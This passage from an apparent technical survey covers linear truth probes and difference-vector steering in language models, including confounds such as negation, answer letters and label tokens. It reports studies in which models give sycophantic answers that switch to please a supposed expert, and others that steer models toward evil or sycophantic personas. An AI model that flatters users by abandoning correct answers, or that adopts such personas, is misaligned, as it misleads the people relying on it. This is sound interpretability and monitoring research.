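Probes trained on the nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings classified the plain Spanish translations well, but they did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false. The truth probes must therefore use something besides likelihood.

Even so, a direction found from plain statements can contain a related confound, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Paris and France go together, whether or not the sentence contains a "not". Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents truth and the second represents association:

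| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The mean difference for the two plain statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). This direction separates the plain statements by a wide margin but misclassifies both negated ones. The mean difference for the negated statements alone is (2, −4). Averaging the two differences gives (2, 0), because association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so it cancels. A larger dataset of plain statements wouldn't help, since association would still go with truth in all of them.

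In the experiments, adding the opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. Part of the gain came from including the word "not" in training, since much of the improvement for the cities data was on other negated statements. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer to datasets with very different wording, which fits the idea that opposites cancel a confound.

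### Does the model use the direction?

The next table adds to the earlier results from Marks and Tegmark's intervention test, in which they tried to make Llama 2 label false Spanish translations as true, or true ones as false. Again, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal.

| Method and training statements | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
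|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference: cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference: cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mean difference: larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Mean difference: larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Mean difference: likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Contrast-consistent search: cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
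| Contrast-consistent search: larger than and smaller than | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

For cities, including the negations increased the effect in all four columns. For number comparisons, including the opposites sharply reduced it in the smaller model, even though the resulting probe was more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this result, but it shows that a direction can become more accurate at detecting truth but less effective at changing the model's answers.

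The test also used only plain translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, so a vector for close association could have had much the same effect as one for truth. That may be why the vector from likely and unlikely text did so well in the first and third columns. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would distinguish the two possibilities. Neither version could distinguish truth from common belief, because the datasets contain only uncontroversial facts.

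### Layers, logical forms and newer models

The two-coordinate example corresponds to a formula that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024:

activation = topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses for negated statements. In the example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

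Their relative strength depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both.

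At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The early layers may link Paris with France before later layers process the effect of "not" on the sentence. A researcher who tested only statements without negation would see excellent accuracy at layer 7 and miss the reversal.

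For statements that take more work to check, such as the sum "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany, the probes became accurate only in deeper layers than for simple facts. The truth directions for these statements also settled less clearly, and no single layer was best for every task.

Larger and newer models seem to handle negation better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute these differences to the models rather than the type of probe.

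The trend is clear, but "success" here meant any AUROC above 0.5, a lenient threshold. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A deeper layer might have given better results on the remaining two topics.

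In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though usually less well on those with "or". The probes could also filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Of the answers that Bao and colleagues sampled, 55% were correct. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct.

*Social Priors* (2026) applied the formula above to a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The general direction perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements. To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the direction, the researchers then used it unchanged on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. Even such high values leave many errors when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the median true-positive rate was only 0.50.

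### From facts to lies and test answers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

The same probes, trained on the five kinds of truth, failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of around 0.55. To produce examples, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. Training after pretraining may have contributed to the failure. Probes trained on four of the five kinds had an AUROC on sycophantic lying of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model but 0.62 in its chat version.

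The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted true statements as lies here because such statements went against the user's expectation. With these labels, a probe for factual truth should rank the statements in reverse, and a probe for honesty should rank them correctly. The probes' AUROC was near 0.5, about what random ranking would give, so they fit neither pattern.

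A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. The case of plain and negated statements shows that this can happen. But a direction that works on every dataset need not correspond to a single feature. Suppose true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction that separates one pair cannot separate the other, yet (1, 1) classifies all four points correctly. The researchers define a truth direction by what it can classify, so (1, 1) would count as a general truth direction under their definition.

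The steering results make combinations of this kind harder to dismiss, because the directions for particular kinds of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered it. The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

Probes for whether a model's own answer is correct seem to transfer less well than probes for whether a given statement is true. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained correctness probes on different question sets for three models and found that they usually transferred only between similar tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared correctness directions from school science questions,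 biology exams and questions about common misconceptions. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, no cosine was above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

Such cosines are hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.17 is about ten times what chance typically gives in 4,096 dimensions, but it also means that the two directions share only 3% of their squared length. More importantly, the ordinary cosine ignores how activations vary. Ying and colleagues propose a version that takes this into account:

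cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the corrected cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less.

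The corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The higher figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the corrected cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly and the other gives similar scores, the other must do well too. Still, the result means that a small ordinary cosine doesn't establish that two tasks use separate truth directions; failures of transfer are better evidence that they do.

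### Truth, falsehood and neither

Subtracting the activations for false statements from those for true ones treats falsehood as the opposite of truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question this assumption. They trained separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, using 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the last group, they used invented words, as in "Grusk is not a synonym of an orgation."

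In models without chat training, the probes for truth and falsehood often worked best at different layers, while in chat models the best layers usually coincided. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the mismatch as slight, and a difference in layers doesn't determine the angle between the two directions at any one layer. Shifting activations along the direction for truth consistently changed the probability of the correct answer in 80% of statements, and shifting them along the direction for falsehood did so in 76%, excluding cases where the intervention failed completely.

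Statements that are neither true nor false pose a larger problem for subtraction. Suppose they lie at (0, 0), true statements at (2, 1) and false ones at (−2, 1). The mean difference between true and false is (4, 0), which leaves out the second coordinate, whether a statement has a truth value at all. The difference between good and bad film reviews likewise left out whether a review expressed an opinion. Contrast-consistent search has a similar limitation. Both answers to a question about grusks should get a low probability, but the loss penalises any pair of probabilities that doesn't add up to 1.

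Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let a mean-difference probe on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct reject statements with unusual scores. On word definitions, it recognised only 7% of the statements that were neither true nor false, while their three-way probe recognised almost all of them. Some of that success may come from the invented words in these statements. The probes for "neither" often worked well in early layers, which the researchers suggest may respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens. Statements about unsettled questions, written in ordinary words, would be a harder test.

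## Steering a model with a difference vector

The truth experiments measured how steering affected a one-word answer. In longer text, a vector can bring out the concept and still be useless, because it may also make the output repetitive or unrelated to the question.

### The procedure

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used a typical set-up for concepts such as positive sentiment and low toxicity:

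1. They computed the mean difference from 256 pairs and scaled it to length one.
2. They chose the layer three quarters of the way through each model.
3. While the model ran, they moved the activation of every token at that layer towards the concept, in the simplest case by adding a multiple of the vector.
4. They had the model write up to 128 tokens per prompt and measured how many of the texts were positive or free of toxicity.
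5. To measure damage, they tested the steered model on ordinary encyclopedia passages and general-knowledge questions.

The researchers reported the model's perplexity on the passages, which measures how badly it predicts them. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is an indirect measure of fluency here, because the model did not write the passages. Other researchers have a second model grade the text the first model generates.

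The multiplier is hard to interpret by itself, because activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore expressed it as a fraction c of the typical activation length L at the chosen layer:

h + c·L·v / ‖v‖

With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation, whatever the model.

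The best-known version of this steering is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. It extends Turner and colleagues' activation addition from a single pair of prompts to a dataset of pairs, where both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but have different answers filled in.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that produces such vectors for character traits, including evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The pipeline needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

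Steering with a difference vector begins with opposite system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), one prompt for evil ends "Prioritize cruelty in your answers" and its counterpart ends "Prioritize kindness and helpfulness". The resulting vector runs from kind to cruel, even though the counterpart is labeled "neutral". For sycophancy and hallucination, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used an ordinary instruction to be helpful as the negative prompt, which is closer to an absence of the trait.

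The model answers the same questions under both prompts. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all the remaining answers under each prompt, and subtract one prompt's average from the other's. This gives one vector per layer.

Without the filter, answers in which the model didn't follow its instructions would shorten the vector. If 30% of the answers meant to be evil were ordinary, the mean difference would be only 0.7v. But filtering each side separately can leave the two sides with different mixes of topics. If a model refuses to give evil answers to medical questions, those questions remain only on the kind side, and the vector then partly represents the difference between medical questions and all others. Dropping both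 answers to a question whenever either fails the filter avoids this.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to monitor a model. They project the model's activations onto the vector before and after further training, and an increase in the projection suggests that the training has moved the model towards the trait. They can use the same measure to identify training texts that are likely to have this effect.

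Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the pipeline to study when these directions form. They used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from 17 points in its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models at this stage don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm" and asked what Alex would do. They collected 100 answers for each side of the contrast for each trait, then tested the vectors on 20 separate neutral questions.

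Usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and they could still steer the finished chat model. Steering towards evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens of training text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The pipeline can't find a direction until the model writes coherently enough to pass the filter, so the directions may form earlier. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

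### A positive average with many failures

Steering can improve results on average yet backfire in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted these cases for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, they computed a mean difference from 250 multiple-choice questions, added it once at layer 13, and tested it on 500 other questions.

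They also varied how they wrote the pairs. A pair could have opposite answers already filled in, opposite instructions, or opposite sets of five worked examples. Using one, two or all three of these gives seven formats. The test questions always had the same plain format.

The researchers measured the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the behaviour, so the difference should rise with steering.

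On average it rose with all seven formats, and no format was clearly best. But it fell for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. A vector with no connection to the behaviour could also lower it for 50% of the questions, for example by favouring answer A when A and B show the behaviour equally often. For the six hardest behaviours to steer, the average effect was negative with some formats.

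These figures count any fall in the logit difference, however small. A drop from 2 to 1.5, for example, lowers the probability of the behaviour's answer from 88% to 82% (ignoring all other tokens), so that answer is still the more likely one. The vectors therefore didn't flip a third of the answers, but steering that pushes the wrong way this often is hard to rely on.

The agreement among the per-sample differences in the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond well to steering, as in Braun's thesis. So did how well the two groups of activations separated when projected onto the mean difference. The measure of this separation, d′, is calculated in the same way as the S that Henry used to compare layers, but from the projected values instead of whole activations. If each group's projected values are normally distributed with equal variances, a threshold halfway between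 the two averages misclassifies 2% of them when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the method itself. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is shorter, and adding a shorter vector has less effect. Braun also found that individual differences tended to be longer for behaviours that were easier to steer. Length is less likely to explain the cases where steering had the opposite of the intended effect, because shortening a vector shouldn't normally reverse its effect.

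The pattern also holds in newer models. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets. They measured how steeply the logit difference rose with the multiplier, and compared this slope with a signal-to-noise ratio equal to S²/2, computed from whole activations. The ratio correlated with the slope in every model, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.82. Across all models, the correlation stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. The agreement among differences predicted the slope almost as well.

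To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and randomly selected other features. The ratio tended to be higher the closer the mean difference was to the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering fails when the estimated direction is poor. But the other features were unrelated to the contrast. If a confound had accompanied the concept in every pair, the ratio could have been high even though the direction was wrong. All the tests on real models were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether well-separated concepts are easier to steer in open-ended text.

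### How many pairs are enough?

A mean difference from a few pairs contains a lot of chance variation. Let q be the total variance of the per-sample differences divided by the squared length of their true mean. If the pairs are independent, the cosine between an average over n pairs and the true mean is roughly

1 / √(1 + q/n)

If a typical difference is twice as long as the mean, q is about 3. If it is four times as long, q is about 15.

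| Pairs | Cosine when q = 3 | Cosine when q = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern. With 5 to 30 pairs, vectors for the same behaviour and format varied enough to hide any differences between formats. With 200 to 500, repeated samples gave nearly the same vector, with cosines above 0.99. In his thesis, Braun compared vectors from smaller samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so these cosines are slightly higher than independent samples would give. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs to reach a stable vector, as the formula predicts if their differences agree more. Adding pairs doesn't remove a confound that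 all of them share.

### Different vectors, similar effects

Braun and colleagues' seven formats worked about equally well, but the vectors they produced for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation is unsurprising, because the activation comes from the answer token when an answer is filled in, and otherwise from the point where the model is about to answer, which requires a different computation. But even among the formats with filled-in answers, cosines were as low as 0.25.

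Other experiments support this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' earliest persona vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but still steered the finished model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that had low cosines with the vector from contrastive activation addition. The best of these had 68% of that vector's effect in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model.

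Such results can occur even if each behaviour has a single direction. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logit difference by approximately the dot product g·v, where g measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose g is (1, 0, 0). The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of only 0.2, but both raise the logit difference by 1 because they have the same first coordinate. The other coordinates don't affect this logit difference, though they may well affect something else.

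The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from successful steering. Any vector with a positive dot product with g will work, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains many such vectors. Success shows that the vector has a component the model responds to, but not that the model represents the concept in that direction.

Since g also depends on the prompt, a fixed vector can have the intended effect on one question and the opposite effect on another. The cases where the effect was reversed are better evidence against a single direction than the low cosines are, though a poorly estimated vector could also cause them.

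### Good at detecting, worse at steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering for the same 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. In the detection test, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, a judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

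| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference had the highest average detection score, although its lead over the classifier and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. Prompting steered nearly four times as well as the mean difference. The classifier steered less than half as well as the mean difference despite detecting concepts about equally well, which fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns. Wu and colleagues scaled both methods' vectors to length one and tuned the strength for each concept, so length is less likely to explain the steering gap here than in Im and Li's comparison.

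The way the researchers made the texts probably contributed to the detection scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma models wrote the others in response to different instructions. The mean difference could therefore reflect authorship and topic as well as the concept. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Rare concepts were also harder to detect. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant texts and raises few false alarms. When half the texts contained the concept, the mean difference scored between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on the model and layer. When only about 1% did, it scored between 0.71 and 0.79.

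Better-matched texts did not make the mean difference competitive at steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single language model wrote both texts in each pair in response to the same instruction. The study compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added many more tests for side effects, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, again on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained method that varies the steering strength from token to token.

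| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering with the mean difference expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The full effect of the mean difference was small, but it kept a large share of that effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more.

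The choice of layer may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues added it at layer 20 in both models, but Wu and colleagues had found that in the smaller model it scored 0.30 at layer 10 and only 0.18 at layer 20. Even the layer 10 score was less than half of what prompting achieved.

Both benchmarks also used models from 2024 and took their concepts from an automatically labelled list, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens. Broad traits such as sycophancy might give different results. A researcher can adjust a vector's strength continuously, which is a practical advantage over a prompt.

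### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0) and two tokens have the activations (0, 5) and (0, 10). Adding (5, 0) gives (5, 5) and (5, 10). The first is now 41% longer and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept direction, while the second is only 12% longer and has a cosine similarity of 0.45. A single multiplier therefore affects some tokens much more than others.

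Aparin and Gaintseva studied the two effects separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on whole activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Removing the length made almost no difference to accuracy, and probes trained on the lengths alone did little better than guessing, so the information about these concepts is in the direction of the activations.

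This result seems to favour methods that rotate an activation towards the concept without changing its length. Let d be the concept direction with length one, r the activation's length, and w the direction of whatever remains after removing the activation's part along d, also with length one. Aparin and Gaintseva replaced the activation with

β·r·(γd + √(1 − γ²)·w)

γ is the desired cosine with the concept, and β changes the length without affecting the angle. With γ = 0.7 and β = 1, the part along w shrinks to 71% of r. Ordinary addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation longer.

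Keeping the length fixed was harmful when the push was strong. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the concept measures changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Addition also did less damage than fixed-length rotation when the researchers adjusted it to reach the same angle for every token. But when they added the same vector to every token, shrinking the results back to their original lengths made little difference. The benefit of extra length therefore seems to depend on how the push varies between tokens.

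Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context. This can't be the whole explanation for Llama and Qwen models, because they rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. The next layer therefore receives the same proportions of concept and context whatever β is. The extra length makes later updates smaller relative to the activation they are added to, but the experiment doesn't show why that would help.

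### How small a push does the model notice?

A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so it is more informative to test how small a push can be and still have an effect. In a preliminary experiment, researchers computed mean differences for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, using 30 matched prompts on each side. They rotated the last token's activation at an early layer a few degrees at a time and measured how much the activation changed near the end of the network.

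Rotating activations towards the contrastive directions had a clear effect at much smaller angles than rotating them towards random directions. This held in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. It also held when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, and when they measured the change in the model's predictions. Their random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, which are a harder comparison than vectors of random numbers. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones.

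One possible explanation is that networks dampen small disturbances spread over many features, which would otherwise interfere with their calculations, but not a push concentrated on one feature. If so, the mean differences lie unusually close to features the model uses. They could still contain a confound, since a direction that combined language with formality might also produce a strong response. The three contrasts are also among the most conspicuous in text. The same test would be more informative for the behaviours that Braun and colleagues could hardly steer, because it is unclear whether the model has a usable direction for them.

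## Confounds that survive the subtraction

Pairing removes what the two sides of a contrast share, but not what changes along with the concept. If every sarcastic text in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark and none of the sincere ones do, the difference vector contains both sarcasm and the exclamation mark.

Suppose the concept adds (1, 2) to an activation, and every positive input also contains a marker that adds (3, 0). Once the shared background cancels, every pair gives

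(1, 2) + (3, 0) = (4, 2)

This vector has a cosine of 0.80 with the concept and 0.89 with the marker. Collecting more pairs changes neither value. Used as a detector, the vector gives a score of 12 to a text with only the marker and 8 to a text with only the concept.

A marker can do harm without being in every positive input. If it adds u, and appears in a share p of the positive inputs and a share q of the negative ones, the mean difference is

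m = v + (p − q)·u

Subtracting the average activations of the two sides cancels a marker that appears in 80% of the inputs on each side, but if a marker appears in 60% of the positive inputs and 40% of the negative ones, a fifth of its effect on the activations remains in the vector.

The statistics that predict good steering don't reveal this problem, and neither do new pairs from the same template, because they also contain the marker. An input with the marker but not the concept would reveal it, but a researcher has to suspect the marker before writing one.

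When the two texts in a pair differ in content as well as style, the vector encodes both, a confound that *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) calls "content pollution". The vector also encodes topics that are more common on one side and words that tend to accompany an emotion. Other markers are easier to overlook because researchers introduce them while building the contrast.

### Answer letters

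In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter is a possible marker, so researchers usually let each letter express the behaviour equally often.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) took this precaution in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, but the letters still affected their results. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 datasets. For each question, they measured how steeply the logit difference rose with the multiplier. In several datasets, increasing the multiplier lowered the logit difference for almost half the questions.

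The slope often depended on whether A or B expressed the behaviour, or whether Yes or No did. The favoured letter was B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. The assignment of answers explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others. A model's ordinary preference for one letter can't explain why the slope depends on the assignment, because that preference would change the logit difference before steering but not the slope.

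One possible explanation is that the letter's contribution differs in size between the two cases. Suppose the behaviour adds (1, 2) to each difference, and the letter adds (3, 0) when B expresses the behaviour but only (−2, 0) when A does. The two differences are then (4, 2) and (−1, 2), and their average is (1.5, 2). This average contains an extra (0.5, 0) from the letters, which pushes every answer towards B even though the letters were balanced.

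A small leftover letter component can matter a lot if the behaviour itself is hard to steer. If the behaviour part of the vector raises the logit difference by 1 and the letter part favours B by 1.5, the total effect is +2.5 when B is the right answer and −0.5 when A is. Half the questions then move the wrong way. The questions would form two separate clusters, as Tan and colleagues saw in some of the datasets that responded poorly to steering.

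Alternatively, the vector may contain no letter component, but later layers may respond to it more readily when one letter is the target. To tell the two apart, a researcher could add the vector while the model answers multiple-choice questions unrelated to the behaviour, where a leftover letter component would still favour one letter. Reporting results separately for each letter would at least show that a problem exists.

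Reading the activation before the answer may not avoid the marker. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write their own multiple-choice questions. It grouped activations from the question text by where the model was predicted to place the correct answer, then used the difference between two groups' means as a vector to steer the answer's position.

### A label mistaken for reasoning

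A vector can also capture the word a model outputs when it reasons correctly, rather than the reasoning itself. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a case where steering seemed to repair a logical failure completely.

Their dataset gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must answer "entailment" or "contradiction". From "Alice is a friend of Bob", it follows that Bob is a friend of Alice. From "Alice is married to Bob", it can't follow that Alice is married to Alice. A third kind of item says that A is next to B and B is next to C, and counts "A is next to C" as a contradiction. (Strictly, it isn't one, since three countries can all border each other, but the dataset has only two labels.)

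The main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on the rules where that answer is correct and got none of 4,957 contradictions right. Most of the 18 models tested recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. But five of the 18 also had an overall accuracy below 5%, so their errors weren't specific to contradictions.

To build a steering vector, the researchers took 100 contradictions that the model answered correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 100 that it got wrong without them. They subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first, at layer 13 of 16. Both groups contained the same kind of logical problem, but every correct answer was the word "contradiction" and every wrong one was "entailment", so the subtraction contrasted the two words as well as right and wrong answers.

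When the researchers added the vector only on contradiction items, accuracy rose to 100%, as it did in three other models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always answers "contradiction" also gets 100% on those items.

Their check, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector to rules the model already handles. It has four steps:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
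2. Add the vector on every item, without first checking which rule the item tests.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, and which wrong answers appear.
4. If accuracy holds, the vector may have repaired the reasoning. If it collapses and the errors are mostly the target label, the vector has only pushed the model towards that label.

Steering reduced accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 2 items before steering and 298 after. Testing the vector on unrelated subjects such as trivia would not have revealed this, because neither label is a possible answer there.

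Several controls support the same diagnosis. In the most informative one, the researchers varied where they added the vector. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, and steering only the label token produced the full improvement, while steering only the reasoning produced none. A vector from PCA lowered accuracy nearly as much as the mean difference did, to 44.2%, and vectors built from failures on a more natural dataset lowered accuracy on that dataset to 35.4%. Random vectors of the same length did not affect the answers.

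The researchers also compared steering with adding a constant to the logit of the target label. The two methods had identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests. On one of these, about family relations, steering switched the model from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time, but accuracy stayed at 50%. The match between the two methods is weaker evidence of their similarity than it seems, because any two interventions strong enough to force the same answer to every question must have the same accuracy.

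Two further controls are harder to interpret. A vector transferred from Llama to a Qwen model through a learned linear map raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. This fits a shared direction for the labels but doesn't rule out other shared content. A vector computed after shuffling the successes and failures also flipped the answers. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the link between labels and outcomes, but shuffling should give both groups the same mix, so they should differ only by chance. Scaling that chance difference to length one makes it large again, and if the label is the main thing that varies, the resulting vector may lie mostly along the label direction.

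The paper is also inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without ruining it on entailments, but the table of strengths lists perfect accuracy at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. Even if the table is right, a uniform shift toward the "contradiction" label could explain it. Suppose "entailment" leads by 4 logits on entailment items and by 1 on contradictions. Reducing its lead by 2 gives the right answer on both, while reducing it by 5 makes every answer "contradiction". In that case the model could already distinguish the two kinds of item, and steering only moved the threshold between the labels.

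The result comes mainly from one model with a billion parameters. The Qwen model was only 45.2% accurate on the entailment rules before steering, so it didn't qualify for the test. Swapping the labels so that each word is sometimes the correct answer would expose the same confound in larger models.

### Two properties that always agree

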